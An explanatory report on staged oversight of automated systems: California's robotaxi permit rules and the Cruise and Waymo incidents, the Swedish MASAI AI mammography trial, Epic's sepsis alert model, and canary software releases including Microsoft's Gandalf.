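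The company defines the domain in which its cars may drive themselves, and the California DMV approves it. Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must also certify that it has designed its cars so that they cannot drive themselves outside that domain. This limit is built into the car, as the refund shop's £50 cap is built into its payment software. The company needs new approval, and usually another 25,000 test miles, to add an area or a type of road, change the hours, lift a weather restriction, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. New driving software is not on the list of changes that need approval, although an update can change how the car behaves on every road in its domain.

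Conditions can also change during a trip, such as when fog forms. The company must therefore describe how the car will reach a *minimal risk condition*, meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't continue. The car may do this by itself, or a person may drive it remotely. A remote assistant, who doesn't steer the car, may also tell it to stop or give it guidance in a situation it can't handle. Remote assistants do much the same job as the shop's staff when a refund request is escalated to them.

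All this works only if the car detects that conditions have changed. If it misses the signs closing a road, nothing prompts it to stop or call for help. Stopping also causes problems. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The California State Assembly reports that emergency dispatchers rang Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

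### The three permit stages

| Stage | Driver in the car | Test miles required first | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Yes | None | No |
| Testing without a driver | No | 50,000 with a driver | No |
| Public deployment | No | Another 50,000 without a driver | Yes, with a second agency's permit |

These mileages apply to ordinary cars and date from 28 April 2026, when the DMV adopted its biggest revision of the rules since 2018. The earlier rules set no minimum mileage between stages. The first stage resembles a supervised pilot, but the test driver takes over when something goes wrong instead of approving each manoeuvre in advance.

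The DMV decides whether a car may drive itself and where. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi and limousine companies, decides whether a company may carry the public and charge fares. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, a company needs the DMV's permit before it can get the Commission's, and a company with only a pilot permit must report service data every quarter and may not collect fares. The two decisions can come months apart. The DMV widened Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, but Waymo still needed the Commission's approval to serve San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

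Cities can't veto these permits. In January 2023 San Francisco's county transport authority asked the Commission to reject Waymo's plan for commercial service across the city, citing emergency calls about driverless cars that had blocked traffic for minutes or hours. The Commission approved the expansion that August. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, collects crash reports and oversees recalls but doesn't approve driverless services in advance.

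Besides the test miles, an applicant for deployment must give the DMV its crash reports and records of hard braking and of cars stuck in traffic lanes. It must also describe its *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the safety case. The rules set no maximum crash rate, so the DMV must judge what risk is unreasonable, much as Utah's officials must judge how much agreement with physicians is enough.

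The mileage requirement can reveal only common faults. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 14.1 times per million miles during their pilot, while Cruise's crashed 58.6 times during theirs and 63.9 times after deployment. At those rates, 50,000 miles would produce 0.7 crashes on average for Waymo and about three for Cruise, enough to raise suspicions about a bad system but not to confirm them. Serious injuries are much rarer. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in its cities have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.7 million miles, so a car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 99% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one.

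### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise had passed through all three stages. In August 2023 the Commission allowed it to run a commercial service around the clock, and within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but could not impose anything milder, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On the night of 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and responded by pulling over.

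The crash therefore happened within the approved domain, and the car dragged the pedestrian because it was pulling out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition, which is normally sensible after a minor side impact. Cruise's cars had by then driven several million miles without a driver. More miles of ordinary testing would probably not have exposed the fault, which occurred only when a person was under the car and the system misclassified the impact.

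Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV said that the video it saw ended with the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise also hired, gave a somewhat different account in January 2024. It concluded that Cruise's staff had intended to show regulators the full video and had played it or tried to, but that a poor internet connection probably interfered in some meetings. Staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it aloud, relying on the video to show it. The firm found no proof that Cruise's leaders meant to deceive anyone, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

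Cruise paid for that report, but later penalties support its central finding that the company left out the most important fact. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports and $112,500 to the Commission. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. It recalled 950 cars to correct the software. It never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service.

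The permit stages did not prevent the injury, but the permit system reduced the risk of another. Halving the fleet left fewer cars that could encounter the same situation, and the suspension took the rest off the road. However, the suspension came 22 days after the crash, and until then Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers despite having the same fault. The delay was partly because the DMV depended on Cruise for information, though the DMV also took 11 days to act after it had the full video.

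An earlier case shows the benefit of catching a fault while a fleet is small. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign less than 2.5 seconds after a rounding error shut down its driving system. The DMV withdrew the company's driverless permit, and the resulting recall covered three vehicles.

### What changed in April 2026

The revised rules give the DMV the intermediate powers it lacked in August 2023. It can now limit a company's fleet size, operating area, road types or hours, or require a test driver in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice but can act at once against an *imminent hazard*, defined as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. The definition sets no numerical threshold for stopping operations. The company may request a hearing before the DMV's director or a DMV hearing officer, but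 the restriction stays in force meanwhile.

The DMV also gets more information. Companies with deployment permits must now send it their crash reports, which the old rules required only during testing. Companies must also report system failures in testing, cars stuck in traffic lanes and total mileage, but they no longer have to report every time a car's self-driving mode disengages. Previously, the DMV learned about stuck cars from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly.

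Police officers can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. They leave the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer considers the driving dangerous. The rules do not require the police to send the DMV a copy, so it again depends on the company to report its own offence. The rules also set no penalty. A separate new law will fine companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

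Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of a request. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also allows driverless lorries on the roads, but requires 500,000 test miles at each stage. According to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, the Commission's separate requirements for taxi services did not change.

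### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do on comparable streets. In a peer-reviewed study of 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their later study of 56.7 million miles, which separated crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo.

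Waymo's latest analysis covers just over 270 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area through the end of June 2026. It estimates that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer crashes with an injury (82% fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 55 fewer with a serious injury or worse (95% fewer). Waymo's crashes are counted regardless of who was at fault.

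Those figures imply roughly 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,026, and three serious ones where they would have had 58. The reduction in serious crashes is large, but three crashes are too few to measure it precisely. If the human estimate is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Deaths are harder to assess because even human drivers would have had only about three in 270 million miles, based on the American average of a little over one per 100 million miles.

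One objection is that people fail to report many minor crashes, while Waymo must report nearly all of its own. Researchers have to estimate the missing human crashes, and if they estimate too many, Waymo looks safer by comparison than it is. The problem is smaller for serious injuries, which are usually reported to the police. As a separate check, Di Lillo and colleagues, working with the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports their results as 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than average and have better brakes and sensors. Compared with recent human-driven models that have modern safety aids, Waymo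 still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also objected that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has mapped in advance. This limits what the comparison can show about other roads, but doesn't undermine it on the mapped ones. In an earlier edition of Waymo's safety data, the human benchmarks covered surface streets but not freeways, where Waymo had its most serious trouble in 2026. Crash statistics also leave out dangerous or disruptive behaviour that doesn't end in a collision, such as blocking a fire engine.

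Even a perfect measurement of Waymo's crash rate would not show that the permits lowered it. Waymo and Cruise held permits under the same rules in the same city, yet Cruise's crash rate in Chen and Shladover's data was about four times as high. The two companies drove different routes at different hours. The data include only about 14 crashes for Waymo and 44 for Cruise, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that size. Waymo also drove about 45% of its 271 million miles in Arizona, Texas and Georgia, which did not have California's sequence of permits. It received its California permits before the state required any minimum mileage, and a careful company might have tested just as thoroughly without a regulator.

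The permits could still have made California's streets safer by removing Cruise. This would lower the average crash rate of driverless taxis in the state without changing Waymo's rate, so Waymo's record would not show the effect.

### School buses in Texas

Waymo's fleet added about 50 million miles to its total between March and June 2026, or about 550,000 a day. At that pace, it covers the 50,000 test miles of a permit stage in just over two hours. A fault that occurs once in a million miles has a 5% chance of appearing in those test miles, but it would occur about every other day across the full fleet.

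In autumn 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin repeatedly recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing the buses while they were stopped to let children on or off. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after a video showed a similar incident in Atlanta. By late November the Austin school district had counted 19 incidents, several of them after Waymo told it that a fix was in place. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, which in this kind of recall means filing a report with NHTSA and updating the software, without returning the cars to a garage. The crash statistics include none of these incidents, because no car hit anyone.

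The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo declined. Texas could not enforce the request through a permit, because until 2026 it let companies run driverless cars without state authorisation if the cars were insured, carried a recording device and could obey traffic law. California's DMV can now order such a restriction by limiting a fleet's hours, although it too lacked that power in 2025.

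Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin under Texas's rules in June 2025. It kept an employee in the front passenger seat at first, though Texas didn't require this. In California, where Tesla then had permission only to test with a driver, its ride service kept a person at the wheel. Comparing Waymo's service in Austin with its service in San Francisco is a fairer way to judge the two states' rules than comparing Tesla's crash rate with Waymo's, because the companies use different sensors and software and Tesla's employees may have prevented some crashes. Waymo's testing missed faults in both cities.

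### Closed freeways in California

In spring 2026, Waymo's cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Popa (2026) reported 13 incidents in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The DMV imposed its own restrictions, and Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year.

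On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Nobody was hurt on Route 101, and Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV, however, found an imminent hazard, citing repeated entries into areas where construction crews were working, and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The correction in June had not solved the problem, whether or not the same software fault was responsible.

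The DMV acted six days after the first November incident, compared with 22 days for Cruise. It barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let the taxi service continue on ordinary streets. The order covers both public deployment and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It continued to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel, so in effect it returned to the first permit stage for freeways.

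Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It has not published a pass mark. A count of encounters with closed ramps and lanes, including staged ones, would be a better measure than freeway miles, because most freeway miles contain no closure.

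## Breast screening in Sweden and sepsis alerts in US hospitals

Neither Utah nor California set up a comparison group, so neither can tell how much its controls changed the outcome. Researchers in southern Sweden used one to test an escalation threshold. In their trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), an AI system scored each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read it. About 106,000 women took part between April 2021 and December 2022, and a random half had the usual screening without AI. Hundreds of US hospitals, by contrast, adopted an AI model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers had adequately tested it.

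### How the score assigns readers

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, because one alone misses some cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the second reading finds only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI trial tested whether a hospital could drop most second readings and keep those most likely to find a cancer.

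The software, Transpara 1.7, rates each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. In the AI group, a single radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read each one that scored 10. Two radiologists also read the mammogram when the software failed to produce a score, which happened for 0.7% of women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

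The refund shop's threshold determines whether a person sees a case, but in MASAI a radiologist read every mammogram. Only radiologists could recall a woman for more tests. If a mammogram's score was wrongly low, one radiologist read it instead of two.

The score also affected how the radiologists read the images. They could see it, and Lång and colleagues wanted it to make them more suspicious of high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. For scores of 8 to 10, the software marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists switched on these marks after reading the image unaided. The software also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

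### From stored images to the interim check

The first evidence came from stored images. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran the AI on earlier mammograms from 429 women who had later developed an *interval cancer*, one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round. Retrospective studies of the version used in MASAI found that 87–90% of the cancers radiologists had detected at screening scored 10, as did 45% of interval cancers. These figures suggested that the score could help identify which women needed a second reading and perhaps help radiologists find cancers they had missed. The studies could not show how radiologists would act when they saw the score.

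For MASAI's live stage, the researchers planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in the existing programme. The detection rates were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 with standard reading, a ratio of 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5). This was good evidence that detection had not fallen sharply and weaker evidence that it had improved.

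The check came late, as the preliminary count was ready only on 20 September 2022, after the 80,000th woman had enrolled at the end of July. If the AI group's true detection rate had been 3 per 1,000, radiologists would by then have missed about 80 cancers that ordinary screening would have found. By a standard calculation, a check at about 35,000 women would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large. The researchers did monitor the overall recall rate throughout, and a drop might have warned them earlier that radiologists were missing cancers. They do not name the person who would have decided to stop the trial.

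### The full results

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | Ratio 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% | Ratio 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

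Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the first three results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the interval cancer rates, the trial's main outcome, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published in January 2026 after at least two years of follow-up.

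The reduction in readings is well established. Only 7.2% of mammograms in the AI group scored 10, less than the 10% the scale was meant to produce, so few needed a second reader. Lång and colleagues assume a pace of 50 mammograms an hour, at which the 48,444 readings saved would take a radiologist about 970 hours. Nobody measured the actual time, and checking AI marks may make a reading take longer.

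Interval cancers matter most because screening failed to catch them and they tend to be more dangerous. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. The confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the AI procedure narrowly passed, but the 12% fall could easily be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), from an expert panel that supports AI-assisted reading, also describes the fall as non-significant.

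Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the comparison group. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest would be cancers that the comparison group still had and would learn about at a later screening, which screening is meant to find early, or cancers that would never have made anyone ill, which lead to needless treatment when found.

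The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Most of the extra ones were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer confined to the milk ducts that may never progress, did not increase. But among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 to 100. Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Harmless cancers would inflate that figure, because each one detected counts as a cancer caught by screening. Lång told Clinical Services Journal that studies of later screening rounds would help establish the long-term benefits and risks.

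### What the trial tested

MASAI tested the whole procedure at one reading centre, and its results do not separate the effects of the parts. Dropping second readings could hardly have increased the number of cancers found by itself, so the increase must have come mainly from the scores, the marks or the instruction to recall the riskiest women. Better radiologists are unlikely to explain the difference, because the same 16 people read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose which. In the AI group only, radiologists needed more than two years' experience to read alone, which excluded one of the 16.

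Despite their instructions, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the software flagged as extra high risk, which helped to keep false positives level. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones leaves 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the comparison group among the last 26,000 or so women. That is a ratio of nearly 1.6, compared with 1.2 in the interim results. Hernström and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the radiologists may have learned to use the software better over time, though chance could produce a difference of that size.

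The AI's place in the workflow seems to matter a great deal. Hernström and colleagues describe two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, that added AI to human reading in other ways. In the Swedish study, for instance, the AI sent high-scoring cases to a meeting of two radiologists. Detection rose by only 4–5% in these studies, but they also used different software, so the workflow may not explain the whole difference.

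Other hospitals have further reasons for caution. The trial used one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced readers, in a country that recalls only about 2% of women. A hospital where one radiologist already reads each mammogram has no second readings to save. The software has also changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares two versions on Norwegian mammograms. Of the cancers found at screening, 93.5% scored 10 under version 2.1, up from 87.1% under version 1.7. The share of interval cancers scoring 10 stayed at about 45%. An upgrade therefore changes which women a cut-off of 10 selects. MASAI's researchers plan to store the trial's mammograms so that they can run later versions on them.

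### Moving the cut-off

Lowering the cut-off sends more mammograms to a second reader, which takes more work but catches more cancers. The table uses invented numbers to show the trade-off. It assumes that 600 of 100,000 women have cancer, and that 500 of those 600 score 10, 50 score 9, 20 score 8 and 30 score lower. It also assumes that one radiologist finds 75% of the cancers and two find 85%, whatever the score.

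| Mammograms read twice (invented example) | Total readings | Cancers missed | Extra readings per additional cancer found, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 150 | – |
| Score 10 | 110,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Scores 9–10 | 120,000 | 95 | 2,000 |
| Scores 8–10 | 130,000 | 93 | 5,000 |
| All | 200,000 | 90 | About 23,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 10,000 second readings. Giving everyone a second reading would take 90,000 more and find ten more cancers. Whether that is worth doing depends on what else the radiologists could do with the time, so knowing the AI's accuracy isn't enough to decide. Second readings may also raise false alarms, which the table doesn't include.

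The real scores follow a similar pattern. Among the first 40,000 women in MASAI's AI group, those with a score of 10 had 208 of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. Radiologists found one cancer for every 212 mammograms with a score of 8 or 9, and one for about every 5,000 with a score of 7 or less. These figures leave out the cancers that a single reader missed, which are the ones that matter for choosing a cut-off. A programme considering changing its cut-off would need to know how the interval cancers had scored. The retrospective studies give some reason for concern, because more than half of their interval cancers scored below 10 and would have had only one reader under MASAI's rule.

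### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, built a sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software at the time of the model's first large outside test in 2021. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score is above the hospital's chosen cut-off. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so an accurate warning would be valuable.

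In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations. The model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranked hospitalisations with sepsis above those without, was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance and well below the performance Epic had reported. With a cut-off of 6, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%).

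Only about 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis. In most of those, clinicians had already given antibiotics promptly. The model caught 183 cases in which they had not, so staff would have had to respond to alerts on about 38 patients for each one who might have been treated sooner. Lowering the cut-off would have caught more cases but produced more alerts.

Epic's figures differed from Michigan's partly because Epic identified sepsis from billing codes. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered billing codes too imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards may look like a good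 prediction but give the doctor no new information.

A later study of nine hospitals found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84.

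The new version is clearly better, but each hospital still needs to set its own cut-off for alerts. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a cut-off of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. With Emory's cut-off, Michigan would have missed many more cases. Most alerts are also still false. At the 60% setting, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The study was not designed to test whether the model saves lives.

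### Silent trials

A silent trial, the medical name for a period in silent mode, could have quickly exposed the first version's weakness at Michigan. The hospital had about eight sepsis cases a day, so a month of hidden scores would have covered about 240, enough to estimate the share of missed cases at roughly 61% to 73%. Staff would have had to look for sepsis in patients who triggered no alert, because the missed cases would be among them.

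Such a trial is much harder to run once a model is live. Wong, Currey and colleagues would ideally have tested both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so the researchers had to measure the new version while clinicians were responding to it. This can make the model appear more accurate than it is, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, and researchers use those orders to identify sepsis. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely.

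Nobody knows how many hospitals run silent trials, because many never publish them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) included 75 of the 891 articles it screened from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as the ranking score. Far fewer checked the AI's outputs against what was actually wrong with the hospital's patients, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. The studies also gave relatively little attention to how staff used the system. There were no formal guidelines for running a silent trial.

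It is also unclear how often silent trials change decisions. The clearest example of one that did is the trial of the kidney model at the Toronto children's hospital. After it exposed the image format problem, Kwong and colleagues corrected the model and ran it silently on two more sets of patients, where it scored between 0.85 and 0.91. They also learned that patients did not know how the hospital would use the AI in their care, and considered this when designing the final interface. The NHS team in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* used its silent results to choose the software's settings and prepare a formal safety case. In both examples the trial improved a project that continued. A hospital that drops a model after a bad silent trial has less reason to write a paper about it, so such cases are probably underreported.

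Project CANAIRI, an international group of researchers, is writing guidance for silent trials. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants them to become mandatory before hospitals adopt medical AI, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A mandate would also have to specify what hospitals measure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model in two ways over 31,951 hospitalisations. The model scored 0.86 when judged on each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when judged on every prediction separately, which is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift. Its individual warnings were wrong 96% of the time, yet a hospital could run a silent trial, report only the first figure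 and switch the system on.

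## Gradual release of cloud software

Enrolling the women for the MASAI trial's comparison took 20 months. A large cloud service can handle as many requests as there were women in the trial within minutes, so operators routinely compare two versions of their software during a release. They install a change on a small share of machines, called the *canary* after the birds that miners once carried to detect poisonous gas, and compare these with the other machines, the *control*. Software then widens the release or reverses it, often without human supervision.

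### The comparison, the stop and the rollback

Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If the operator installs it everywhere, 20% of all requests fail. If it gets only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate rises by just one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. The operator therefore has to count errors separately for each version, which shows a 20% error rate for the new version and almost no errors for the old one.

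Both versions have to run at the same time, so that a change in traffic, such as the start of the working week, affects them equally. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guidance for a release tool built by Netflix and Google, also recommends comparing the canary with a newly started copy of the old version that has the same number of machines and the same traffic. Otherwise the canary might look slow only because its machines have just started.

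The stop threshold is a limit on the gap between the two groups. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures that users would notice getting worse, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without affecting users, and engineers who get repeated false alarms start to ignore the check or turn it off. Spinnaker lets engineers mark a measure as critical, so that a bad result on it alone can fail the release.

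Large faults show up almost at once. If the old version fails on one request in 1,000 and the new one on one in five, 100 requests to the canary will produce about 20 errors where the operator expected none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the operator needs about 9,000 requests. A busy service handles that many in seconds. A service that gets 1,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them to the canary would need six months.

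Dwell time also depends on the kind of fault. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs overnight can miss them. If a program takes three hours to encode a film, a one-hour test cannot show whether the film comes out right. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, begins with a single machine or a similarly small unit. Graphite quotes AWS's typical minimum waits as one hour after that step, 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group. AWS also waits for a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests of a particular type. By the 3/n rule, 100 requests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

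Rollback works only if the old version can still run. If the new version has saved data in a format that the old one cannot read, rolling back causes a second failure. AWS tests for this before release, and its sample checklist for code reviewers includes whether the change can be rolled back (AWS 2021). At AWS, a colleague's review of the code is the last human approval, and after that the release advances or reverses automatically. At Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, the team that owns a service must write down in advance how it will measure success, how the rollout will proceed and what happens if a step fails (Cloudflare 2026). The decision owner still makes the decisions, but before the release begins.

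### Microsoft's Gandalf system

When an operator releases one change at a time, a rise in errors is fairly easy to trace. But Microsoft's Azure cloud had more than 300 releases a day, and about 45% of its clusters of machines received several on the same day. Hardware and networks also fail for unrelated reasons. Microsoft built Gandalf to work out which release, if any, had caused a fault (Li, Cheng and colleagues, NSDI 2020).

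Gandalf uses the past 30 days to forecast how often each kind of fault should occur, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. A flagged fault on a machine counts as a vote against every release installed on that machine beforehand and as a veto for every release installed afterwards, since a release cannot cause an earlier fault. Gandalf sorts the votes into four time windows and gives most weight to faults within an hour of installation. For each window, the score is the weight multiplied by log((P − B + 1)/(B + 1)), where P is the number of votes and B the number of vetoes. With 40 votes and one veto, the natural logarithm is about 3. With 40 votes and 30 vetoes, it is about −1, because the fault was already common before the release.

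Gandalf also checks where the fault occurs. Suppose 50 machines have the fault, and in the same period 46 of them (92%) received release A and 20 (40%) received release B. Gandalf ignores any release below 80%, so it rules out B. A classifier trained on engineers' judgments of past releases then decides whether A has affected enough machines and customers to justify stopping it. A quick version of this analysis takes about five minutes and covers faults within an hour of installation. A slower version takes about three hours and looks back over 30 days. Gandalf caught one network update that crashed machines between 24 and 72 hours after installation.

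In 2018, Gandalf checked more than 1,200 regional releases of the services that manage Azure and stopped 39. Two of the 39 were false alarms, and Gandalf approved two other releases that were faulty. Its *precision*, the share of stopped releases that were faulty, was therefore 37 out of 39, or 94.9%. Its *recall*, the share of faulty releases that it stopped, was also 37 out of 39 by the usual definition, but Li and colleagues report 99.8%. That figure roughly matches the share of approved releases that were sound, and a system that approved everything would score about 97% on that measure.

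Gandalf also monitored the software on the machines that run customers' programs, and caught 155 critical failures there with a precision of 92.4%, which implies about 13 false alarms. Li and colleagues do not give the number of releases examined. They report 100% recall, meaning that no faulty release caused a high-impact outage. This figure excludes any smaller failures that Gandalf missed. Gandalf stopped 99.2% of the releases it judged faulty before they reached full production.

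Li and colleagues also measured what each part of the system contributed, which MASAI could not do. Using real releases, they compared the full method with versions that each lacked one part. Checking where faults occurred raised precision by 77%. Engineers can adjust how much each kind of fault counts. Without their adjustments for new kinds of fault, recall fell by 73.2%, so Gandalf depends on people to keep it up to date.

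People can also overrule Gandalf. It once stopped a release of the service that allocates computing capacity, and the team responsible insisted that the faults were unrelated to the release. The release manager had the stop bypassed. Gandalf stopped the release again at the next stage, and the team investigated and found that its change had caused the faults. A fix was already in place when customers began to report problems.

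Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze, the navigation app company, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Neither Waze's estimate nor Microsoft's figures come from a trial that released some changes without the safeguard.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

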